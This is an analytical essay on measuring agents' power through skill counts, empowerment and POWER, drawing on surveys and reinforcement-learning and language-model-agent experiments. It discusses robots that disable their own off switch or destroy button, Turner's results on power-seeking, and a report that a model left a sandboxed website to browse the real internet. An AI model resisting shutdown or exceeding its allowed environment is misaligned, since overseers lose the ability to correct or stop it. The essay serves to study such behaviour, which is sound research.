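One way to supply that judgement is to consider several preferences that a person might have. Under Foster's *effective freedom*, menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if, for each of these preferences, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. Jill might come to prefer teaching to engineering, so adding teaching to a menu of only engineering gives her more freedom. If she would never prefer teaching, adding it leaves her freedom the same.

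Foster's second example is Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some nights she wants as much dancing and as little fighting as possible, and on others she wants the opposite. Of four films, W is nearly all dancing, X is mostly dancing, Y is mostly fighting and Z is nearly all fighting. Her ranking of the films in one mood is the reverse of her ranking in the other. Even so, {W, Z} clearly offers more effective freedom than {X, Y}, because it contains her favourite film for each mood.

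Some pairs of menus, such as {W} and {Z}, are still unranked. Foster ranks them by counting the films that each menu makes unnecessary. A film is unnecessary if, whatever Kamala's mood, the menu contains something at least as good.

| Menu | Films on the menu | Films in Foster's count |
|---|---|---|
| W and Z | 2 | 4 |
| W and Y | 2 | 3 |
| X and Y | 2 | 2 |
| W only | 1 | 1 |

The result of Foster's count depends on which preferences are possible. With a single preference, it ranks menus by their best option, as standard economics does. If every conceivable preference is possible, no option can substitute for another, and the method reduces to counting options. Simply counting options is therefore equivalent to assuming nothing about what the person might want.

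Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option under each one. POWER has the same structure, with reward functions instead of preferences.

### What people say about larger menus

Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, France, Turkey and the United States, to study how people judge menus of options. Participants read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two identical patients whose insurance plans let them choose from different sets of hospitals for a low-risk operation. Each hospital had one percentage score for its staff (excluding doctors) and another for comfort. The choice would not affect either patient's overall health.

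Each participant compared 15 pairs of plans. For each pair, they said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which patient had the better plan, all things considered. Ferreira and colleagues then matched each person's answers to the most likely of 23 ranking rules, allowing for mistakes.

When participants judged freedom, 68% fit rules based mainly on the number of options, and 38% fit plain counting. Only 3% fit rules based on several reasonable preferences. When they judged which plan was better overall, only 16% fit the number-based rules, and the largest group, 37%, fit rules based mainly on the best option.

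The difference is clearest when people compare a plan that offers three mediocre hospitals with one that offers a single excellent hospital. 69% thought the first offered more freedom, but 73% thought the second was better. This is how people would answer if they separated the amount of freedom from the value of the options, as Carter does. It also suggests that few people would use a count to decide who is in the better position.

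Individual answers can be compared with the axioms:

- **Anonymity** had only modest support. When each plan had one hospital, with scores of 80 and 80 in one case and 60 and 60 in the other, 55% said that the two patients had equal freedom. Another 42% said that the patient with the better hospital had more.
- **Strict monotonicity** was also controversial. When a plan with two good hospitals gained a third with scores of 20 and 30, 55% said that this added freedom, 30% said that it made no difference and 15% said that it reduced freedom.
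- **Similarity** made little difference. Adding a hospital much like the existing ones increased freedom according to 73% of participants, and adding a clearly different one did so according to 75%.

The last comparison is a weak test of the objection about the two cars, because respondents said only whether a new hospital added freedom, not how much. Someone who thinks a near-duplicate adds only a little would give the same answer in both cases.

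Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether people value freedom for its own sake. They looked at cases in which a participant said that one plan offered more freedom but that its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. If the participant still judged the freer plan better overall, the researchers took this as a sign that the person valued freedom in itself. Participants made this judgment in 48% of such cases, and 85% of those who faced at least one such case made it at least once. About a third did so at least once when the freer plan's best hospital was *worse*.

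In the case with the very bad third hospital, the paper reports that 49% of the relevant answers valued freedom for its own sake, which is about 1,660 people. But only about 1,206 people judged the larger plan to be better. The other 450 or so must have thought that the *smaller* plan offered more freedom and was better, so they may well value freedom, but they weren't valuing an extra option.

The survey's conclusions are also limited by its setting, since no plan had more than three hospitals and participants judged other people's plans with nothing at stake for themselves. Ferreira and colleagues mention an earlier laboratory experiment in which people valued a menu less than its best option alone, possibly because they were afraid of choosing badly. The survey is good evidence that people use the word "freedom" largely to mean the number of options, but weaker evidence of how much they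 would give up to have more options themselves.

### Which lessons apply to skill counts

In a deterministic world with enough labels and fixed observed features, the maximum skill count is the number of distinguishable results an agent can produce. It therefore satisfies Pattanaik and Xu's three axioms, and anyone who uses it to measure power has to accept all three.

Anonymity is easier to accept for power than for freedom. An agent that can produce only one result controls nothing, whether that result is good or bad. The problem for power is independence. Take three possible ends to a voyage:

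- a: the ship arrives safely and a cabin lamp is on
- b: the ship sinks and the lamp is on
- c: the ship arrives safely and the lamp is off

An agent with only option b has no control, and neither does an agent with only option c. If we add a to both menus, independence implies that {a, b} and {a, c} give equal control. Deciding whether the ship sinks then counts as much as deciding whether the lamp is on, since each gives a skill count of 2.

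Giving better outcomes more weight, as some measures of freedom do, would make this problem worse. If a safe arrival is worth 10 and a sinking is worth 0, the agent that controls the lamp scores 20, because both of its options end in a safe arrival, while the agent that controls the ship scores only 10. A measure of power has to weigh the *difference* between the outcomes an agent can choose from, which is very large for the agent that controls the ship.

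Effective freedom has a similar problem. If no reasonable passenger would prefer to sink, the option of sinking the ship adds nothing to a passenger's freedom, but it adds a great deal to the power of someone who might want the ship to sink or who could threaten to sink it. Measures of freedom can leave out terrible options because they concern what is worth having for the person who chooses. Individual power also leaves them out if its goal family contains only things that people would reasonably want. That restriction suits a measure of people's power better than a measure of a machine's.

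Skill counts do have one advantage over the menus in this literature, because they fall when an agent's results are unreliable. Pattanaik and Xu assume that a person who picks an option is certain to get it.

The word "power" can cause confusion. Sen quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote that a person too poor to buy something lacks power, not freedom. Power in Knight's sense is close to what Sen calls positive freedom, which is what a person can actually choose to do or achieve. Peter Morriss, in his 1987 book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, likewise treats power as the ability to bring things about, and he distinguishes this from power *over* other people. He also separates what people can do in general from what they can do in their actual circumstances. A trained captain locked in a cabin can steer a ship in the first sense but not in the second.

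Theories of freedom of choice compare the options open to one person, so they can help to measure that person's power to bring things about. Power over others also depends on the options open to everyone else. Two captains may have the same options, including the same courses to steer and the same ability to sink the ship. If only the first captain's passengers can remove their captain, the second captain has more power over the people on board.

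## Whether trivial behaviours can outscore control of one decisive resource

Suppose one agent can set ten lamps to any on-off pattern in a single step, which gives it 1,024 distinguishable skills. A second agent can only open or shut the main valve of a town's water supply, which gives it two. Nobody depends on the lamps, but the hospital, the fire brigade and every household depend on the water.

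The lamps also score higher on the other measures if every end state counts equally, as the first two columns of figures show. The last two columns are based only on whether the town has water, assuming that the water keeps running whatever the lamp agent does.

| Measure | Lamps, all end states | Valve, all end states | Lamps, water only | Valve, water only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum skill count | 1,024 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
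| Empowerment | 10 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Individual power | 10 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER, n/(n + 1) | 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

Every ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed. The skill count and empowerment reverse because the observed features O are limited to the water, and individual power and POWER reverse because the goals or rewards depend on the water and not on the lamps. The goals have to include "the town has no water", even though hardly anyone wants that, because if the only goal were "the town has water", both agents would attain it and tie at 0 bits.

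### How much more the water has to matter

Most real cases lie between these extremes, because the lamps matter a little. Suppose the total reward is a lamp reward plus a water reward. Each lamp pattern's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each water state's reward is drawn the same way between 0 and w. Choosing the lamp pattern raises the expected lamp reward from 0.5 to 0.999, a gain of about 0.5. Choosing the water state raises the expected water reward from w/2 to 2w/3, a gain of w/6. The valve agent therefore has more POWER when w is greater than about 3.

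Individual power requires a much larger imbalance. Suppose the goal family contains all 1,024 lamp patterns, G goals that need running water and G goals that need the water to be off. The lamp agent can attain 1,024 + G of these. The valve agent can attain 1 + 2G, because the lamps already show one pattern. The valve agent therefore ranks higher only if someone lists more than 1,023 separate goals that need running water and as many that need it off.

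The two thresholds differ because a thousand lamp patterns together can add at most half a point to POWER, while each pattern adds a full unit to the sum used to calculate individual power.

Ji and colleagues prove that skills can be informative without being at all useful. Their guaranteed minimum return assumes that rewards are distributed alike across all states. If rewards vary less in some directions than in others, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance. A direction with 1% of the standard variance reduces the guarantee to a tenth, and a direction with no variance reduces it to zero.

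Their proof covers, for example, an agent that can go to any of K rooms, where the reward varies between draws but each draw gives every room the same reward. The skills carry γ log₂ K bits, where γ is the discount factor. K can be as large as we like, but choosing between the rooms adds no reward. The lamp agent is in this position when the reward depends only on water.

They prove a similar result for rewards that change gradually with distance. If all the agent's destinations lie within a distance ε of one point, and the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, then the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2ε. A dial with a million readable settings inside one millimetre could give an agent almost 20 bits of empowerment but hardly change such a reward.

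### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a formal example in which a useless set of controls gets the higher score. A person stands in a hub with a board of seven toggle switches and doors to four rooms. Being in each room is a possible goal. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a toggle or wait.

A robot decides which of a person's controls work without knowing the person's goal. It can either make the toggles respond and keep the doors shut, or open the doors and freeze the toggles. The environment is deterministic, so the person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of trajectories they can produce.

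With the toggles working, each step has eight possible results, because the person can flip one of the seven toggles or leave the board as it is, either by waiting or by trying a door. Different sequences of results give different trajectories, so three steps give 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits.

When the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, and then has to stay there. That gives 4 × 3 = 12 trajectories. Waiting throughout adds one more, for a total of 13, or about 3.70 bits.

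A person who wants to reach one of the four rooms tries its door at once. If only the toggles work, the person never gets in, and the trajectory is the same whichever room they want. If the doors work, the person always gets in, and the trajectory shows which of the four rooms they wanted, which is 2 bits of information. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would still choose the toggles, because they give 5.30 bits more empowerment than the doors.

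For N goals, m toggles and T steps, the two values are

- toggles: T log₂(m + 1)
- doors: log₂(NT + 1)

The gap can grow without limit. Adding toggles raises the value for the toggles without changing the value for the doors. Adding a step multiplies the number of toggle trajectories by m + 1, but adds only N door trajectories. With four rooms (N = 4), seven toggles (m = 7) and ten steps, the values are 30 bits for the toggles and 5.36 bits for the doors.

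Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that the toggles always score higher if there are more toggles than goals, so that m is at least N + 1:

(m + 1)ᵀ ≥ (N + 2)ᵀ ≥ 1 + T(N + 1) > NT + 1

The second step is Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + x)ᵀ ≥ 1 + Tx, with x = N + 1. This condition is sufficient at every horizon, including a single step, but longer horizons need fewer toggles. With four rooms, one toggle overtakes the doors at the fifth step, with 32 trajectories to 21.

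Part of this gap arises because entering a room ends the person's choices, while the toggles remain available at every step. We can remove this effect by counting only final states. After three steps, the board can show any pattern with at most three toggles changed, which is 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 patterns, or 6 bits. The person can end in the hub or one of the four rooms, which is 2.32 bits. The toggles still score higher, but a board of seven can never show more than 128 patterns, so the gap now has a limit unless someone adds toggles.

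The example is artificial, but its main feature is common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that human goals are few and coarse compared with the environments people pursue them in. People care whether a room is clean, but not where each dust particle is. An agent that could arrange the dust would have an enormous number of distinguishable skills.

The paper is about the empowerment of a person whom a robot helps, so applying its result to an AI's own skills is an extension. The arithmetic still works if we put the AI in the person's place and treat the two sets of controls as two situations it could be in. With enough labels and a discriminator that sees whole trajectories, the AI could have at most 512 distinguishable skills in one situation and 13 in the other.

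The list of goals doesn't carry over as easily, because the model assumes that the person wants to be in one of the rooms, while an AI might want a particular pattern on the board. Still, if the rooms matter to people and the toggles don't, the AI has the higher count in the situation where it controls nothing that matters to people.

### Resources that open further options

Defenders of counting can reply that control of an important resource rarely remains a single two-way choice. Whoever controls a town's water can trade it for other things, and these new options will raise the count if the observer measures over a long enough period.

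An experiment by Ji and colleagues gives some support for this. They used a five-by-five grid with walls, where the agent needed a key from the end of a hallway to enter part of the grid. When they rewarded the agent for being in states with high potential empowerment, it picked up the key and moved to the centre of the grid. The key has only two states, held or not held, but the agent's empowerment reflected the places the key opened.

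*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) makes the same point about a simulated taxi. Picking up a passenger gives the taxi new ways to affect the world, and the paper calls places where this happens "gateways".

To apply this to the valve, suppose its holder gains three new independent two-way choices at each step, for example because three more townspeople agree to follow instructions in return for water. After t steps, the holder can make 1 + 3t two-way choices, including whether the valve is open. The number of possible end states is then 2^(1 + 3t):

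| Step | Valve holder | Lamp agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 1,024 |

The valve holder matches the lamp agent at the third step and passes it at the fourth. If keeping the bargain means leaving the valve open, the valve holder loses one of its choices but still passes the lamp agent at the fourth step.

This calculation assumes that the holder can convert water into other kinds of control. If the townspeople have their own wells, or if the holder cannot make them an offer, the count stays at 2. The new choices also have to be independent. Three people who must all do the same thing together add only one two-way choice. Heitzig and Potham similarly suggest that a person's power in bits could plausibly rise in proportion to their money if they can pay others to make independent choices in their favour.

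The horizon must also be long enough. If the measurement stops at the second step, the lamps score higher, by 1,024 to 128. In an extreme case from Salge and colleagues, an agent in a room whose walls are one step away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. The taxi paper also says that empowerment will typically detect gateways only if they are within the horizon.

Ji and colleagues show the effect in an eight-by-eight grid with a wall and a door. When the discount factor made the agent look about two steps ahead, the door and the middle of each side could all have high empowerment. When it looked about 20 steps ahead, where empowerment was high depended on the location of the door.

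A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent can get from any square of a maze to any other within 100 steps, all squares have the same empowerment at that horizon. In the valve example, the lamp agent might have time to walk to the waterworks and take the valve, in which case the count would no longer show who holds the valve now. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects to empowerment partly because the choice of horizon is arbitrary.

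The count also depends on which features are observed and how many labels there are. If O contains only the valve's position, the count stays at 2 however many townspeople obey. If O also includes their actions, the agent still needs at least 8,192 labels to show its full advantage at the fourth step.

Finally, the calculation counts end states, which fits the n-step version of empowerment in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). If whole trajectories count instead, the lamp agent gains 10 bits per step because it can choose a new pattern each time. If the valve holder can make each new choice only once, it gains 4 bits per step, one from resetting the valve and three from the new choices. After four steps the lamp agent leads by 40 bits to 16, and its lead keeps growing. The valve holder can overtake it only by also revising earlier choices. If it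 can reset all of them at every step, it draws level at the fifth step and moves ahead at the sixth.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* mentions counting only the trajectories of stationary policies as a possible compromise. A stationary policy always does the same thing in the same state. With one toggle that starts off, such a policy can leave it off, turn it on and leave it on, or keep switching it back and forth. That makes three trajectories, however long the agent continues. This stops repeated toggling from inflating the count, but it doesn't give a toggle less weight than a valve.

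The reply works well for general-purpose resources such as keys and money, whose value lies mainly in the options they open. It works less well for water, because the count includes only what the valve's holder can get in exchange for it. If the holder shuts the valve, the town is in serious trouble, but the holder gains no new options. The comparison also depends on how many trivial options the other agent has. If that agent had 100 lamps, the valve holder's count would not pass theirs until the 34th step.

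### A veto over one's own shutdown

A veto is harder to convert into other options, because it only lets the holder prevent something. Suppose two robots can each set ten lamps, and the second can also disable its own off switch. If O shows whether the switch works, the first robot's maximum count is 1,024 and the second's is 2,048, the same as if the second had an eleventh lamp instead of control over its switch.

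If O shows only the lamps and nobody tries to use the switch during the measurement, both robots have a count of 1,024. The veto ensures that the second robot can carry on as before, but doesn't enable it to do anything new in that time.

The result is very different if the operators are certain to press the switch before the end. Suppose the lamps go out when a robot stops, and O also shows whether the robot is running. The first robot then has one possible end state, while the second has 1,025 because it can display any pattern or let itself be turned off.

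In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues also treat shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave. With independent uniform rewards, the first robot's POWER is 0.5 once its shutdown is certain, and the second robot's is 0.999. Their theorems about keeping options open apply to many environments with such a state.

In practice, operators may press the switch very rarely. If they press it in 1% of runs, the first robot loses its choice of pattern in those runs, so the information falls from 10 bits to 9.9 and the maximum count falls to about 955. The second robot's maximum is still 1,025. The veto raises the count by about 7%, while one more lamp would roughly double it.

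People want an off switch mainly for the rare runs in which someone tries to stop the robot. An evaluator could measure the veto properly by looking only at those runs, where the counts are 1 and 1,025. But the evaluator would first have to know that shutdown is worth testing.

Measuring attainable goals doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that tries to increase a person's long-term power and can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button, because the person has more power with its help and destroying it would end that help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to press the buttons too often or its help makes too large a difference.

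The model has four goals concerning the buttons, one for each combination of the robot being paused or not and destroyed or not. A working destroy button raises the number of these goals the person can attain from two to at most four, so it is worth at most 1 bit, and the robot's help may be worth more. The ability to destroy the robot counts in the sum like any other goal, so people who think it should take priority have to give it extra weight.

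Heitzig and Potham do have a way to protect a small amount of power when they combine the power of several people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

Here I is each person's individual power, and ξ sets how heavily the total is weighted towards the least powerful. Suppose ξ = 2 and four people have 1 bit each. Each contributes ¼, so the sum is 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so even unlimited power for the other three can't raise P above its earlier value.

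With this formula, one person's last two-way choice can outweigh thousands of new options for others. However, the protection depends only on how little power the person has left, not on what the choice controls. Someone who can only choose whether a lamp is on gets the same protection as someone who can only choose whether they have water.

### When the count and control of the resource agree

To state the general condition, we can split the information as we did for old and new features, this time into features that matter, M, and the rest, X:

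I(Z; M, X) = I(Z; M) + I(Z; X | M)

The valve agent has 1 bit in the first part and 0 in the second, while the lamp agent has 0 and 10. The count ranks the valve agent lower because its 1-bit advantage in the first part is smaller than its 10-bit disadvantage in the second. Whenever an agent's advantage in the first part is greater than any disadvantage in the second, the count ranks the agents in the same order as their information about M.

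This always happens if both agents have the same control over irrelevant features. For example, an agent with the valve and ten lamps has 11 bits, compared with 10 for an agent with only the lamps. It also happens if O contains nothing irrelevant, as in the water-only columns of the first table. A convertible resource can meet the condition when O includes enough of the options the resource opens within the horizon.

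If one agent can do everything another can do and more, the maximum count and attainment can't rank the two in opposite orders, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide which features belong in M. This is true of the reacting and committed agents in the dangerous grid. Neither the valve agent nor the lamp agent can do everything the other can, so an evaluator has to decide which features belong in M to know whether their counts rank them correctly.

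Even when M is well chosen, some things in it matter more than others. If M includes the town's water and three traffic signals, an agent that controls the signals has 3 bits, while an agent that controls the water has 1.

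## Whether more skills have meant more success in experiments

Researchers can make skill counts and success rise together by basing the goals on the same features that distinguish the skills. If the discriminator tells skills apart by the agent's final square, and the task is to end on particular squares, an agent with more skills will nearly always do better. So we need to know how the goals were chosen in any experiment that links the two.

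### When every square is a goal

Strouse and colleagues didn't take it for granted that a larger repertoire is useful. To test whether it is, they compared ordinary skill learning in their four-room grid with a version that added their bonus, DISDAIN.

The bonus is the entropy of the discriminators' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose there are two discriminators and two labels. If one discriminator is certain of the first label and the other is certain of the second, their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of zero. The agent then gets a bonus of 1 bit for reaching a place the discriminators haven't learned about. If both give each label 50% because the skills really overlap, more training data wouldn't help separate them, and the bonus is zero.

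Without the bonus, agents never exceeded 30 skills and barely left the first room. With it, they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90 of the possible 103. The comparison uses the better half of 20 runs for each method. A simpler bonus for ending on rarely visited squares also worked.

Strouse and colleagues then made each reachable square a goal. Each agent had one attempt at each goal, using the skill that the discriminator rated most likely to end there. Agents with more skills reached more of the squares.

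It is unsurprising that success rose with the number of skills. If each of n skills always ends on its own square, and the discriminator has learned which, the agent reaches n of the 103 squares. Its success rate is then n/103, which is 29% with 30 skills and 87% with 90. The test does confirm that the agent can pick out the right skill when it needs one, but it provides very little evidence about whether a higher count helps with anything else.

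Coarser goals could reverse the order. If the only goals were to reach each of the four rooms, an agent with 20 skills that all end in the first room would achieve one goal. An agent with four skills, one for each room, would achieve all four.

### Agreement in random environments

In the random environments of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, every outcome was also a goal, but the measures still weren't interchangeable. They computed empowerment, goal revelation and attainment directly from a table of outcome probabilities for each of the 50,000 states, so any disagreement between the measures can't be due to a badly trained discriminator.

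Empowerment and goal revelation correlated more strongly with each other (average Kendall's τ of 0.75) than with the attainment score (0.58 for empowerment and 0.62 for goal revelation). The same state scored highest on both in 57.8% of environments, compared with 41.8% for goal revelation and the attainment score.

This result is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests, because each environment had 50 states and two unrelated rankings would agree on the best one only 2% of the time. The state with the best attainment score also ranked, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

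One reason for the disagreement is that the same action can be best for two goals, as it was in a third of the states. People then act the same way whichever of the two goals they have, so the result doesn't reveal which one it was, although they may have a fair chance of reaching both.

The agreement also weakened as the tables grew. With three outcomes and four actions, τ was 0.86 between empowerment and goal revelation and 0.69 between goal revelation and attainment. With eight outcomes and twelve actions, the figures were 0.70 and 0.56. Even the largest table is tiny compared with a real environment, and we can't tell from three sizes where the decline would stop.

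All these figures come from environments without irrelevant controls like the toggle board, so we should expect skill counts to agree less with success where people care about only some of the results.

### Atari scores

Game scores are a better test because a game's makers decide what earns points without knowing what a discriminator will later receive. Strouse and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games, with 64 labels and skills that lasted 20 steps. The discriminator received only each skill's final state.

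The DISDAIN bonus raised the skill count across the set of games. Strouse and colleagues measured success by having an agent switch between its skills at random and recording the points it happened to collect. In games where it was possible, they also measured how much of the game the agents had explored over all of training. Both measures improved with the bonus.

The scores are the best evidence in the DISDAIN experiments that higher counts go with success, because nobody chose the goals to match the count. But the bonus both gives the agent more distinguishable skills and sends it to unfamiliar places, where there may be points to collect, and either effect could have raised the scores. Exploration is even weaker evidence that skills are valuable, because the bonus rewards it almost directly.

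Comparing games would help separate the two explanations. If extra skills were responsible, scores should have risen most where the skill count rose most, even among games with similar gains in exploration.

Random switching is also a strange way to measure power. An agent with one skill that wins the game and 63 that lose it has a great deal of control if it can choose the winning skill, but it will usually score badly if it picks at random. The test shows whether useful behaviour is common in the repertoire. Measuring attainment would mean testing how well the agent could do with the best skill for the job.

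### Standing, running and reaching

The largest early comparison was less encouraging for skill learning. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced *URLB*, a benchmark in which agents first practise without a task for up to 2 million steps, then get 100,000 steps to learn each of 12 tasks. Two simulated walking robots have to do things like stand, run, flip or jump, and a robot arm has to reach for four places.

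They tested eight methods. To keep the comparison fair, all of them used the same learning algorithm and differed only in what they rewarded during practice:

- Three rewarded the agent for finding situations that a model predicted badly.
- Two rewarded it for visiting states unlike those it had already visited.
- Three, including DIAYN, rewarded it for learning labelled skills.

A score of 100% meant matching an agent trained on the task itself for 2 million steps. The best methods scored between 40% and 70%. The skill-learning methods did worse as a group than the other two groups. None had the best average score on any of the 12 tasks, including the four reaching tasks, which are the most like the target squares in the grid.

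More practice didn't reliably help either. In 9 of 18 comparisons across all three groups, scores stayed flat or fell as practice got longer.

These results count against the idea that rewarding distinguishable skills is the best preparation for useful tasks. They don't directly test whether agents with higher counts do better, because they compare methods. The benchmark also makes little use of a large repertoire. An agent with skills spends its first 4,000 steps on a task choosing one of them, then trains that skill for the remaining 96,000, so its other skills make no difference after the choice, however many it has.

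### Why DIAYN had looked better before

DIAYN had earlier produced skills such as running and jumping in similar simulated bodies. In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) traced part of the difference to a rule about when an episode ends.

They used a one-legged hopping robot in two sets of environments. In OpenAI Gym, where DIAYN had done well, an episode ends when the robot loses its balance. In the DeepMind Control Suite, on which the benchmark is based, every episode lasts 1,000 steps. They compared DIAYN with a method that rewards prediction errors and one that gives the agent one point per step regardless of what it does.

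In the Gym version, DIAYN beat the prediction-error method, but the agent with the constant reward beat both. In the version with fixed episodes, DIAYN and the constant-reward agent scored almost nothing, while the prediction-error method still made some progress.

The constant reward contains no information about skills. It works in Gym because the episode ends when the agent falls over, so the agent learns to stay up to keep earning reward. The environment's designers had built part of the task into that rule. Without the rule, DIAYN can earn its full reward from static poses on the floor.

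This makes earlier successes of skill learning harder to interpret. Even if an experiment has no explicit task during practice, its rules may still favour useful behaviour. Anyone who wants to show that a high count leads to success without human guidance has to check for this and for overlap between the goals and the observed features.

### How later methods caught up

The CIC paper also introduced a skill-learning method of the same name. On the benchmark, across 12 tasks with ten runs each, it scored 79% higher than the next best skill-learning method and 18% higher than the next best method of any kind. The score was the average of the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad ones.

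Laskin and colleagues argue that the objective was sound and that earlier methods failed because they estimated mutual information badly. These methods used small sets of skills, so agents could make every skill recognisable without varying their behaviour much. Their own method, CIC, describes each skill with 64 numbers, compared with 16 or fewer in the earlier methods they discuss. It trains a network to match skills with the changes of state they produce.

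However, CIC's reward depends on how far each change of state is from its nearest neighbours among earlier ones, not on whether anyone can recognise the skill. These distances give an estimate of the entropy H(O). Mutual information is H(O) − H(O | Z), and the reward leaves out the second term. An agent that wanders widely in the same way under every label would have a high H(O) and a skill count of 1. The skill labels still influence training, because they shape the space in which the program measures distance.

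Other researchers disagree about how to classify such a method. *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) groups CIC with the methods that reward varied states, because CIC did best on the benchmark with that reward alone. *AMPED* (2025) puts it in both groups.

The later paper *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) also combines skill learning with an incentive to explore. Its method scored 77% on the benchmark, well above methods that only explore.

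The poor results of 2021 therefore no longer show how well skill learning works. But the methods that did better changed the agent's reward, either adding something to the count or replacing it, much as METRA did, so their success isn't evidence that a higher count helped.

### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, by Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner, tests whether a measure that doesn't refer to goals can predict the performance of language model agents that browse websites and use software tools.

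Their measure is the average information that an agent's next action carries about a later state, given the current state:

E = average of I(a; s* | s)

Here a is the action, s is the current state and s* is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. The average is over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes.

They call this effective empowerment. It isn't a skill count, because it uses no skill labels, and it isn't a channel capacity, because it depends on how the agent actually acts rather than on the most informative way it could act. Suppose an agent can go left or right at a junction, and the two paths never meet. Its action carries 1 bit if it chooses each path half the time and 0 bits if it always goes left, even if it could go right. The channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

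The states aren't directly available in text, since many different sentences can describe the same one. The program that estimates the measure, called EELMA, works roughly as follows:

1. A language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers.
2. A network learns to score how well a later observation fits the current one. Another score also takes the action into account. Training raises both scores for observations that really came later and lowers them for observations from other runs.
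3. The program averages the second score minus the first.

If a result has a 50% probability after the agent's action and a 12.5% probability averaged over the actions the agent usually takes in that state, the difference should be log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

### Games with random goals

Song and colleagues first checked EELMA in two small games: a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. In both, they could estimate the same quantity directly by counting what followed each action. The two sets of estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means that both sets rank the states in the same order.

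The estimates were less reliable when the wording changed. After another language model rephrased the observations, the average estimate stayed about the same in the grid but fell from 0.22 to 0.03 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where the direct figure was 0.30.

In the same games, the estimates closely followed average reward, both across different language models and across changes such as removing the instruction to reason step by step. When Song and colleagues removed that instruction, the estimate dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

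But these games have the same problem as the target squares. The goals were random squares and random arrangements of disks, and EELMA estimates how predictable those same states are. An agent that reliably heads for a different goal in each run will take different actions from the same position, and those actions will predict where it ends up. EELMA never receives the goals, but they produce much of the variation it measures. If every run had the same goal, a perfect agent that always took the same route would have an effective empowerment of zero.

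### Websites and customer service

WebArena, a set of imitation websites, separates the goals from the measured features more clearly. EELMA works from the text of each page, while the goals are tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues tested four models on four sites. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward on GitLab, Reddit and a shop's administration pages, but almost no relationship on the shop itself.

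Those correlations must have been calculated from more than one average per model, because four points without ties can have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or 1, but nothing in between. The calculation may have counted EELMA's three training runs separately, in which case the points weren't independent.

The result also depends on the measure of success. Song and colleagues used discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower solutions. On plain success rates, OpenAI's o3 did better than GPT-4o on three of the four sites, although GPT-4o had the higher effective empowerment on all of them:

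| Site | GPT-4o, bits | o3, bits | GPT-4o, tasks solved | o3, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.51 | 0.38 | 14% | 12% |
| Reddit | 0.71 | 0.39 | 14% | 17% |
| Shop administration | 0.46 | 0.36 | 15% | 17% |
| Shop | 0.69 | 0.55 | 13% | 15% |

The measure ranked these two models correctly for speed, but mostly incorrectly for completing the task. Both models failed more than four-fifths of the time, so the results may not carry over to stronger agents.

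Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation is only 0.39. Pooling is a harder test than comparing models on one site, because some sites offer every model more to do, but it still matters for comparing agents that work in different places. Simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was did worse, with correlations between −0.38 and 0.16.

In two of the mismatches, control that was irrelevant to the task raised the score. On the Reddit tasks, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the imitation site in about 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet. Its actions affected what it saw next but didn't help with the task.

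The other mismatch came from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests with software tools. Song and colleagues tried three sizes of Qwen2.5. On airline requests, the larger models had higher effective empowerment and did better, but with only three models, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. On retail requests, where all three models solved only 3% to 7% of the tasks, the smaller models had higher effective empowerment. They invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. An observer could predict the error from the command, so EELMA counted the errors as influence.

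Song and colleagues suggest that the measure is less informative when every model is close to complete failure. This is sensible, but an evaluator needs success rates to know whether that is the case, and when success rates aren't available is exactly when a measure without goals was supposed to be useful. Song and colleagues recommend using it alongside measures of task success.

### What the login experiment detected

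The most interesting result concerns individual actions. Song and colleagues changed the shop's administration site so that agents had to find a password and log in before they could do anything else. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True mutual information between actions and later states can't be negative, but the estimate can.)

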